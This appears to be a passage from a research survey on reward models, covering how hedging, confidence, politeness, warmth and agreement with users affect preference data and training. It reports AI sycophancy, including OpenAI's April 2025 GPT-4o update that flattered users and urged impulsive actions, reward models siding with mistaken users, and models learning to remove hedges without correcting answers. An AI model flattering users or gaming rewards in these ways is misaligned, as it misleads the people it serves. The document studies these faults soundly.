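Ordinary preference data is a poor guide to this relationship because confident wording affects what annotators believe. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and uncertain in others. One group of crowdworkers rated the responses' quality, another marked errors, and a third rated their assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

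Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors when responses were assertive. The crowdworkers also thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not show which caused the other. The instruction to sound unfamiliar with the topic also probably changed more than the tone. The missed errors are stronger evidence because they come from comparing the crowdworkers' judgements with a separate check of the same text.

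More recent evidence suggests that people still struggle to spot errors behind confident messages. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) asked people to judge from an AI system's usual messages alone whether it had picked the right puzzle piece. Participants accepted 78% of its wrong moves and 79% of its correct ones.

Zhou and colleagues looked for a similar bias in reward models by using an open one to score short answers about capital cities in 30 common phrasings. Plain answers averaged 4.03, answers expressing certainty 0.82 and hedged answers −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged answers corresponds to a predicted 99.7% chance that annotators would choose the plain one.

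The data used to train that reward model shows a much weaker preference. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and in direct comparisons annotators chose hedged texts about 9% less often than plain ones. Most of these texts were longer than the answers about capitals, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the reward model seems to have greatly amplified the annotators' mild dislike of hedging. Annotators also chose plain texts slightly more often than texts that emphatically expressed certainty.

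Annotators may be partly right to dislike hedged answers. When Zhou and colleagues prompted language models to express their confidence, hedged answers were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. Annotators who marked down hedged answers would therefore often have been marking down wrong ones. But a language model trained on the resulting rewards may learn to remove "I think" without correcting the answer, because that is much easier.

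Newer reward models have the same fault. *One Bias After Another* tested the reward model that Zhou and colleagues had used and four more recent ones. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When only the correct answer had the hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

Numerical confidence produces a similar result. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of responses from RewardBench and added a line stating a random confidence score, between 7 and 10 for high confidence or between 0 and 3 for low. When two copies of a response differed only in this line, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with high confidence, whether the response was good or bad. This preference is reasonable for good responses, so the fault is visible only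 in the bad ones.

AI judges respond to such wording too. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that it affected all five judges tested, though it affected the more capable ones less. The judges tended to prefer neutral wording to emphatic wording. Readers take neutral wording as confident, so this preference does not show that the judges favor modesty.

### Removing the bias or tying confidence to correctness

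Reward models penalize hedging, which gives designers a good argument for invariance, since a reward model that ignores honest doubt is better than one that penalizes it. *One Bias After Another* tests a related remedy. It finds the direction in each reward model's internal numbers that best separates hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracts it. Afterwards, each reward model scored direct answers higher on questions where it could pick out the correct answer, and hedged answers higher where it could not. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

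This is an improvement. The reward models stopped penalizing hedges in general, but they did not become invariant to hedging, because their scores for hedges still depended on whether they could identify the correct answer. Strict invariance would also have removed this useful preference.

A second experiment in the same paper shows the danger of removing too much. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. They then measured how strongly that label correlated with whether the reward model had identified the correct answer. A reward model that ignored the labels would have no preference among them, so there would be no correlation. The table shows the correlation before and after the researchers removed the directions that encoded the labels.

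| Reward model | Before | Half removed | Fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation for the two Skywork-Qwen models but cut it by more than half for the two models that had started with the highest correlations. In the latter two, the response to the labels evidently contained information about correctness as well as bias.

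Leng and colleagues tried to reward the relationship itself. In one of their methods, they remove the confidence statement from an answer, score what remains, and compare that score with a running average of recent scores. They then adjust it:

final reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5), with confidence between 0 and 1.

If the running average is 1.0, an answer that scores 1.5 ends up with 1.9 with a stated confidence of 0.9, but with 1.2 with a stated confidence of 0.2. An answer that scores 0.5 ends up with 0.1 at the higher confidence and 0.8 at the lower. Higher stated confidence therefore raises the final score of an answer that is above the average and lowers it for one that is below. This method and a related one made language models better calibrated without a general loss of accuracy.

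The formula has two weaknesses. It treats an answer as good if the reward model scores it above average, so any error in judging quality carries over to the judgment of confidence. And because the adjustment is linear in stated confidence, a response always scores highest by stating 0 or 1, even when 0.6 would be accurate.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) avoids both problems by using questions with known answers and the Brier score. The language model gives an answer and the probability that it is right. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated probability. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.60 − 0.33 = 0.27 when the model claims 90%, and 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 when it claims 60%.

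Under this reward, a model gains nothing by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. That answer would earn exactly 0, while an answer with probability p of being right, stated with confidence p, earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average. A likelier answer therefore always earns more. This would not hold if a logarithmic penalty replaced the squared error, because an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, would earn about −0.07 on average, less than the certain mistake.

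Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. Ordinary training, which rewarded only correctness, gave 63.0% accuracy and an average gap of 0.37 between stated confidence and accuracy. The Brier reward gave nearly the same accuracy, 62.1%, and reduced the gap to 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21 with the Brier reward, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training, so the improvement in calibration carried over only in part.

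These results apply to questions whose answers a program can check, and to confidence stated as a number. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to estimate a model's confidence in each claim and train the model to express it in words, with a matching hedge. The hedge then matches the model's confidence, but that confidence may be misplaced. For open-ended advice about medicines, someone still has to judge which claims are right, and preference data seldom contains that judgement.

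Someone must also decide when a model should give no answer at all. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The paper suggests a λ of 1 for homework help, which sets the threshold at 50%, and a λ of 100 for medical diagnosis, which sets it at about 99%. An assistant that followed the 99% threshold would rarely mislead patients, but it would also decline many questions on which an answer with an 80% chance of being right would be helpful.

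### The case against rewarding hedges

Many hedges give the reader very little information. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) put 142 factual questions to five openly available models and recorded their unprompted hedges. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so the hedges carried some information. But 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Given one right and one wrong answer, a reader judging by the wording would identify the wrong one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

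Readers may also misunderstand hedges. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that people differ substantially in how much doubt they read into the same phrase, and conventions also differ between languages. Readers who notice the doubt may still not use it well. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and others in which hedges such as "I'm not sure" made people accept fewer answers but did not make their decisions more accurate.

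The most practical objection is that a language model will learn to hedge everything if hedging raises its reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, includes a penalty for this reason. Each description is allowed a number of uncertain phrases that grows with its length. Every phrase beyond that number multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra phrases reduce it to about 61% of its value. The penalty counts phrases without checking whether the doubt is justified, so a model could lose reward for honestly hedging its description of a very blurred photograph.

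These are strong objections to a bonus for hedging, but they don't support ignoring hedging. A reward based on the Brier score discourages empty caution as well as false confidence. If a source is right 90% of the time on some set of questions, stating 90% confidence gives it a score of 0.09 (lower is better), while a cautious 60% gives it 0.18.

### What makes a hedge informative

The experiment by Poelitz and colleagues shows how much the placement of hedges matters. An AI system had to choose puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions. Participants read recorded exchanges and said whether they would accept each move. Four groups, with 167 people in total, could not see the system's board, and each group saw a different version of the system's messages.

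| Message | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and hedges based on the system's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

The researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves. Acceptance of those moves fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedge. Acceptance of correct moves hardly changed.

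The system's own hedges did less well. Acceptance of the wrong moves they marked fell from 57% to 41%, which could be chance. Acceptance of the correct moves they marked by mistake fell from 87% to 49%, though there were only 13 of these. About 69% of the system's hedges fell on wrong moves, little better than random placement, since 64% of all the moves were wrong. The experiment therefore compares almost perfect targeting with almost none, and most real systems probably fall somewhere in between.

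There is some reason to expect that models could get better at placing hedges on the answers most likely to be wrong. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a simple predictor based on the models' internal states accurately estimated the probability that their answers were right, while the models' stated confidence was systematically too high. At least some models therefore contain information about their own reliability that they do not express in their answers. Readers can also learn to use good hedges. When Zhou and colleagues ran 50 rounds of their quiz with hedges only on wrong answers, participants made the right decision 97% of the time on average. The researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so the average for all participants is probably lower.

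A description of the piece helped participants even without a hedge, because it gave them something to check. A hedge that names the source of the doubt also gives the reader something to check. Sadi and colleagues removed the key detail from each of their questions, producing ones like "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, they stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail in only 5.7% of cases. Adding "If you mean Geronimo" would have shown the reader which chief the answer assumed, which "I think" does not.

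Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, draw a similar distinction for medical answers. Their draft rubric includes a five-point scale for how an AI response handles uncertainty. False certainty in a doubtful case scores 1, and a generic hedge such as "please consult a doctor" scores 2. A score of 3 requires naming the source of the uncertainty, and a 4 requires confidence in proportion to the evidence. A response that scores 5 also separates what is established from what is probable, possible or unresolved and, where relevant, suggests how to reduce the uncertainty.

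By this scale, "It is probably best to ask a pharmacist" would score about 2 as an answer to the painkiller question. An answer could score much higher by explaining that the painkiller can raise blood pressure, that its effect on the tablets depends on which ones the user takes, and that a pharmacist can work this out from the name on the packet. The same rubric gives top marks for handling an emergency only if the advice to seek care contains no hedging that could affect what the patient does. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether different raters would give the same scores.

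Evidence from HealthBench suggests that physicians can apply written standards for hedging roughly as consistently as other standards. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by physicians on whether AI responses met particular criteria. Physicians disagreed in 19.2% of cases about hedging, the lowest rate among seven groups of criteria, and in 22.5% of cases overall. Genuine medical ambiguity did not make disagreement more likely, but missing context or an ambiguous question raised the odds about two and a half times. In the painkiller example, the missing context is the name of the tablets, so a good response could ask for it.

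## Politeness and deference to the user

Politeness and agreement with the user are different features, though designers often list both as superficial because both are ways of treating the person who asked. The user with the painkiller question, for example, mentioned having taken the two medicines together before without trouble. An assistant could politely contradict this user, or it could reply "Sure, take it," which agrees without being especially polite.

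| Term | What the wording does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Observes good manners and avoids giving offence | "Thank you for checking. I wouldn't take it regularly." |
| Warmth | Expresses care for the user and their feelings | "It's miserable to be in pain and unsure what you can take." |
| Flattery | Praises the user more than they have earned | "What a brilliant question. You clearly know your own body." |
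| Deference to the user's factual opinion | Gives weight to what the user believes is true | "You felt fine last time, so it's probably safe for you." |
| Deference to the user's authority over their own aims | Lets the user decide what they want | "Since you'd rather not add another tablet, here are some other ways to ease the pain." |

In the polite example, the assistant thanks the user and then gives unwelcome advice, so it is courteous without being deferential. Deferring to the user's aims is usually right, because the user should decide how much pain is worth putting up with, but it is wrong to defer to the belief that feeling fine means the combination is safe, because the painkiller can raise blood pressure without the person feeling anything. The assistant can still defer on facts the user knows better, such as which tablets are in the cupboard.

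The opening sentence of the deferential painkiller answer defers in both ways. It rightly leaves the decision to the user, but it gives how they felt last time as the reason.

### What politeness does for a reader

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson based the best-known theory of politeness on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", a person's public self-image. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and contradicting someone threatens it. Negative face is the wish to be left free to act, and advice and warnings threaten it because they put pressure on the person to do something. An honest answer to the painkiller question threatens both the user's positive face and their negative face.

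Brown and Levinson describe several ways to handle such a threat. A speaker can be blunt ("Not for regular use"), appeal to the hearer's wish for approval ("You're right to be careful with these"), or soften the imposition ("You might want to check with a pharmacist"). A speaker can also hint or say nothing.

If the theory is right, tone is part of what an answer does for its reader. A correction that humiliates people may be accurate and still fail, because they stop reading or look for a kinder source. Brown and Levinson do expect bluntness in emergencies, when nobody minds a shouted "Watch out!" But the theory describes conversation between people, and a correction from a machine may not threaten anyone's face as much. Critics also doubt that the theory holds in every culture.

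The theory also helps explain why politeness and sycophancy are easy to confuse. Brown and Levinson list avoiding disagreement as one strategy for protecting positive face. This is harmless between friends discussing a haircut, but an assistant that avoids disagreeing with a user about medicines fails to answer the question. Politeness is only a matter of tone if the response still includes the unwelcome content.

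### How much people favour politeness

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed three public collections of preference data to find out which traits people prefer in AI responses. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by two expert and two non-expert annotators. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations, mostly on controversial or value-laden topics. The third is a sample of 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts.

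For each pair, an AI annotator (Gemini 2.5 Flash) picked the response that showed more of a trait, such as politeness, or recorded no difference. The researchers then compared these labels with the human choices, using a measure they call strength:

strength = (2 × share of differing pairs in which people chose the response with more of the trait − 1) × share of pairs that differ in the trait

In MultiPref, 34% of pairs differed in politeness, and people chose the more polite response in about 70.5% of those. The strength is therefore (2 × 0.705 − 1) × 0.34, or 0.14. A strength of 0 means that the trait did not help predict the choice, and the maximum is 1. The table gives the strength for five traits and, among pairs that differed in each trait, roughly how often people chose the response with more of it.

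| Trait | MultiPref | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| More polite | 0.14 (70%) | 0.15 (63%) | 0.01 (50%) |
| More formal | 0.08 (61%) | 0.17 (64%) | 0.03 (53%) |
| Friendlier | 0.12 (71%) | 0.09 (62%) | 0.02 (53%) |
| Agrees more with the user | 0.00 (52%) | 0.01 (56%) | 0.04 (66%) |
| Agrees even if the user is factually wrong | −0.01 (32%) | 0.00 (46%) | 0.02 (65%) |

Arena voters were almost indifferent to politeness, while the other two groups clearly favoured it. A designer who trained a reward model on MultiPref would therefore have much more politeness bias to remove than one who used arena votes. The subject matter may explain part of the difference, since people arguing about religion or politics have more reason to care about manners than people who want a spreadsheet formula. But it doesn't explain the preference in MultiPref, which doesn't focus on such topics. MultiPref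 annotators mostly judged other people's conversations, and they may have been considering how an assistant ought to behave.

Agreement shows the reverse pattern. Arena voters favoured responses that agreed with the user, even when the user was wrong, while MultiPref annotators rejected such responses about two times in three. The strengths are so small because very few pairs differed in this respect (5% in the arena data and 2% in MultiPref). Even so, people who like courtesy evidently don't always like agreement, and a method that treats the two as one feature will be wrong about at least one of these groups.

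These are correlations, so a polite response may have won because it was also fuller or more careful. The labels are also less reliable than the precise figures make them appear. In a comparison by Findeis and colleagues, their Gemini annotator rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses much more polite than GPT-4o's (0.47), but a Claude annotator rated them less polite (−0.22). The comparison between datasets is safer than the absolute figures, because the same annotator labelled all three datasets.

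### How training amplifies agreement

A mild preference for agreement in the data can become a strong habit in the assistant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They use "sycophancy" narrowly, for endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied, and leave out flattery and emotional validation, which other researchers include. They analyse an idealised form of training in which

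new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a language model endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time, and every endorsement scores 0.5 higher than every correction. With β at 1, the share of endorsements rises to 41%. With β at 4, it rises to 76%. A model that endorsed the belief only 1% of the time to begin with would reach just 7% at the higher setting, so an assistant that is sure of its facts has some protection against a bad reward model.

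A designer who checks only that corrections score higher than endorsements on average can miss that training may make endorsements more common. Suppose corrections always score 1, while 95% of endorsements score 0 and the other 5%, which are beautifully written, score 4. Endorsements then average only 0.2. Weak training (β = 0.1) reduces them from 30% to 28% of responses, but strong training (β = 1) raises them to 37% because it heavily favors the few responses with very high scores.

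Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to a previous answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsements had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made sycophancy more common, while on the rest it made sycophancy rarer.

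These reward models favoured correcting the user more often than not, but a failure rate of 30 to 40% is high for questions with known answers, where the case for correction is clearest. The researchers also wrote the mistakes into the prompts, so the figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary users get misled.

The source of the bias is less certain. Shapira and colleagues report a 2024 finding by Sharma and others that people were more likely to prefer responses matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. This may be because supportive answers feel kinder, or because annotators share the user's misconception and prefer answers that agree with it. If the second explanation is right, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is.

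The reanalysis by Findeis and colleagues offers a rough check of the conjecture. Arena voters wrote their own prompts and favoured agreement with mistaken users, as the conjecture predicts, while MultiPref annotators did not write their own prompts and did not favour such agreement. But PRISM participants, who also judged answers to their own prompts, slightly disfavoured it. The three groups differed in so many other ways that these results neither confirm nor refute the conjecture.

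Preference records also cannot show what agreement does to people's judgement afterwards, since nobody follows up with the users.

### Whether warmth costs accuracy

It may be hard to train a model to be warm without also making it sycophantic. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to be warmer also became more sycophantic. The researchers gave instructions to rewrite responses with empathy, reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and the manner of a trusted friend, while keeping every factual detail the same and adding very little length.

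An original response and its rewrite therefore come close to a counterfactual pair for warmth. If the instructions worked, the facts in each pair were identical, yet training on the warm versions still made the models less reliable. One possible explanation is that reassurance and agreement go together in most human writing, so a model that learns one also learns some of the other. "Providing sincere reassurance" may also be hard to separate from content, because a user who wants to hear that the painkiller is safe won't easily be reassured by an answer that says it may not be.

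This is a good argument against rewarding warmth without checking accuracy afterwards. It is a weaker argument for penalising warmth, since making a model warmer is different from leaving its warmth alone. A reward model that ignores warmth would at least not push the assistant in the harmful direction.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5

OpenAI has had to settle these questions for a product with several hundred million users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described as making "subtle changes to the way it responds". By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the update had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act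 impulsively.

In an unusually full account of how this happened, OpenAI said that it had, among other changes, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The new version did well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. No test before launch measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI sided with the users over the experts, a decision it later called wrong.

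The experts had mostly noticed a change in GPT‑4o's tone and style. A developer that regards tone as superficial is likely to discount such complaints, but in this case they were the best warning available. Users really had liked the responses, and OpenAI overruled that preference on the ground that the responses were not good for them. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous".

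Four months later, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint. Many users found GPT-5 cold when it replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5 To Make It Warmer And Friendlier* describes a perception that it was too formal and detached. OpenAI gave paying customers GPT-4o back, and TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users* quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, promising a GPT-5 that would be warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

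These users missed what came after the sycophantic update, which the company had withdrawn in April, and were not asking for the update itself. Some of them plainly cared most about the model's manner. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026, it said 0.1% of users were using it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". A designer who considers warmth superficial would have to tell this person that what they valued was not part of the product's quality, while one who worries about emotional reliance would agree that the warmth mattered but count it as a harm.

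OpenAI eventually let users choose ChatGPT's tone, which they can now do through settings for warmth and enthusiasm and base styles such as "Friendly". The company has also kept adjusting the default, making it more conversational in January 2026 and more "measured and grounded" in February. It offers no setting for agreeing with false beliefs. In effect, it treats warmth as a matter of taste for users to decide and sycophancy as a fault that they can't opt into. That distinction seems sensible, although the study of warmth training suggests that making a model warmer may also make it somewhat more sycophantic.

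Such settings create the same problem for warmth as for length, because a reward model that ignores warmth cannot give a higher score to a friendly answer when the user has asked for one.

### Should a reward model ignore agreement?

*One Bias After Another*, which tested five reward models for bias against hedging, also tested them for agreement with the user. The researchers kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and recorded how often the reward model scored the suggested answer highest.

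| Reward model | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

On these questions, a reward model that ignored the user's opinion would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. That is a strong case for ignoring it, but the case depends on how the questions were selected. *One Bias After Another* tests each reward model only on questions it initially got right, on the reasonable ground that considering the user's opinion might be sensible when the model is wrong.

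"Ignoring agreement" can also mean two different things. The sensible version keeps the answer fixed and changes the user's opinion, so "This painkiller can raise blood pressure" should score the same whether the user believed it or doubted it. The other version keeps the user's opinion fixed and changes the answer. If the user says, "This painkiller can raise blood pressure, can't it?", then "Yes, it can" and "No, it can't" would have to get the same score. This would be absurd, because once the user has taken a position on a factual question, changing whether the answer agrees also changes whether it is accurate.

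As a toy example, suppose a reward model detects truth only weakly and gives a true answer 0.3 points, but has learned from training on human preferences to give agreement 0.5 points. The table shows how many more points the agreeing answer gets than the disagreeing one under each choice.

| Treatment | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Same score for agreeing and disagreeing | 0 | 0 |
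| Same score whatever the user's opinion | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Smallest penalty that stops amplification, applied only when the user is wrong | +0.8 | 0 |

Without a correction, the reward model scores an answer that flatters a mistaken user above the true answer. Disregarding the user's opinion fixes this, and the true answer then scores higher whether the user is right or wrong. But when the user is right, the lead of the answer that confirms their view shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.3. If the reward model could not recognise the truth at all, the lead would be zero, because the correction would have removed the only evidence available. Users are often right, particularly about their own work and lives, so this loss could be serious on specialised questions.

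The last row follows a proposal by Shapira and colleagues, who would penalise agreement only on prompts that contain a false belief. They prove that, in their idealised setting, the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic also changes the trained model as little as possible. The model still gets full credit for agreeing with people who are right. But a model that endorsed false beliefs 30% of the time before training would still do so at the same rate afterwards, and lowering that rate would require a larger penalty. Someone also has to know which beliefs are false and detect agreement that may consist only of selectively chosen facts. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the penalty in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

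Training a reward model to disregard the user's opinion is attractive because it needs no list of false beliefs, but it is hard to do. *One Bias After Another* tried removing the direction in each reward model's internal numbers that encoded agreement, a method that had worked for hedging. The researchers could not reduce agreement with wrong users without losing some agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining did not clearly reduce sycophancy either. Wang and colleagues tested their method only on prompts in which the user was right.

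Even a perfect method for training reward models to ignore deference would have to apply only to the user's opinions about facts. If the user says they would rather not take another tablet, the reward model should penalize an answer that recommends one, but a model that ignored the user's wishes would not. A label such as "agrees more with the user" covers deference to both opinions and wishes, so whoever applies it, human or AI, has to separate the two case by case.

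The user might also say, "I felt fine last time, so I'm happy to take the risk." This combines a false belief with a legitimate choice. A good reply would explain that people can't usually feel their blood pressure rising, suggest asking a pharmacist to check the tablets, and leave the decision to the user. A reward model would have to credit the reply both for contradicting the user's belief and for deferring to their choice.

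## What disagreement among annotators shows

Suppose four annotators compare the plain and detailed painkiller answers, and two choose each. The preference data will show the tie but not its cause, so a designer who wants to know whether detail matters could interpret the split in three ways.

The vote may contain errors, for instance if two annotators skimmed the detailed answer and missed the warning about kidney disease. It may reflect taste, since some people like short answers on any subject. Or it may reflect need or purpose, if one annotator pictured a patient with kidney disease, who needs the warning, and another pictured a patient without the disease.

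If the vote contains errors, it is poor evidence of whether detail matters. If it reflects taste, all four annotators care about detail, but some want more and others want less. If it reflects need, detail makes the answer better for some users, and a reward model that ignored detail would serve those users poorly.

| Reading | Same person judges the same pair again | Same person judges other prompts | The prompt states who is asking and why |
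|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Choice often changes | No consistent leaning | Split may remain |
| Taste | Choice stays the same | Leaning stays the same | Split remains |
| Need or purpose | Choice stays the same if the imagined user does | Leaning changes with the prompt | Split mostly disappears |

Repeating a question won't expose errors that come from a false belief, because those errors are stable. An annotator who wrongly believes that kidney disease has nothing to do with painkillers will reject a warning about the link every time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, so repeating the question also won't reveal that they interpret it differently.

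### Whether people agree with themselves

Few preference datasets contain repeated judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to their own past queries, one of which drew on stored information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They kept their strong preferences 74% of the time and their slight ones 59%. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change.

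Ten people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests a baseline for judging disagreement between annotators. If all annotators had identical tendencies and each reversed a third of their own choices, any two of them would also disagree about a third of the time. Disagreement between annotators therefore has to exceed the rate at which they reverse their own choices before it is evidence of a difference between them.

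On some questions, annotators seem to have steady views of their own. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that when annotators rated the similarity of two responses a second time, no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. Ratings by different people had correlations of 0.69 for similarity of form and 0.45 for similarity of meaning. But judging similarity may be easier to repeat consistently than choosing a favourite.

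Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM's 1-to-100 ratings for accidental repeats. They found 44 cases in which a person had scored identical text at least 15 points apart, and attributed 25 of these to people having no real preference. One participant rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, people had apparently formed a view on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The 44 cases were selected because their scores were inconsistent, so they don't show how common such inconsistency is.

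Inconsistency may not average out, either. In a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the other half did. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily right, because someone who rates nearly everything at the top of the scale will also look consistent.

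### What annotators split over

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, made the most direct attempt to find out why annotators disagree. They used MultiPref, which has four judgements of each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset of about 12,000 pairs in which three to five annotators scored each response for helpfulness. They counted a pair as split if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were split. Annotators had strong preferences in both directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

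The researchers read 100 random split pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. A pair could have several causes. Three of the researchers then tested the categories by labelling 50 new pairs from each dataset, and reached moderate agreement.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task open to more than one interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
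| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For a MultiPref prompt about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Annotators often disagreed about refusals in MultiPref but rarely did in HelpSteer2, possibly because MultiPref includes prompts from a collection designed to test harmlessness.

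Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors". The table supports part of this, because few disagreements involved a plain mistake in a response. But the researchers inferred the causes by reading the responses and did not ask the annotators to judge the pairs again. They therefore could not tell whether an annotator consistently preferred long answers or just thought in the moment that the longer one looked thorough.

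"Predilections" also covers differences in need as well as taste. Zhang and colleagues class complexity as a matter of style, yet explain that people disagree about it because they picture users with different backgrounds and goals. Many disagreements over unclear tasks also reflect different needs, since a request such as "Pretend you are a postgresql server" could come from someone who wants a simulated database or someone who wants a joke. A designer who attributed all these disagreements to taste would treat some features as optional even though some users depend on them.

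People often describe what they want in terms of purpose. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 PRISM participants' written instructions for an ideal assistant. Many distinguished between what it should do by default and on request, which a choice between two answers cannot record. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and a few meant a willingness to give unpopular views.

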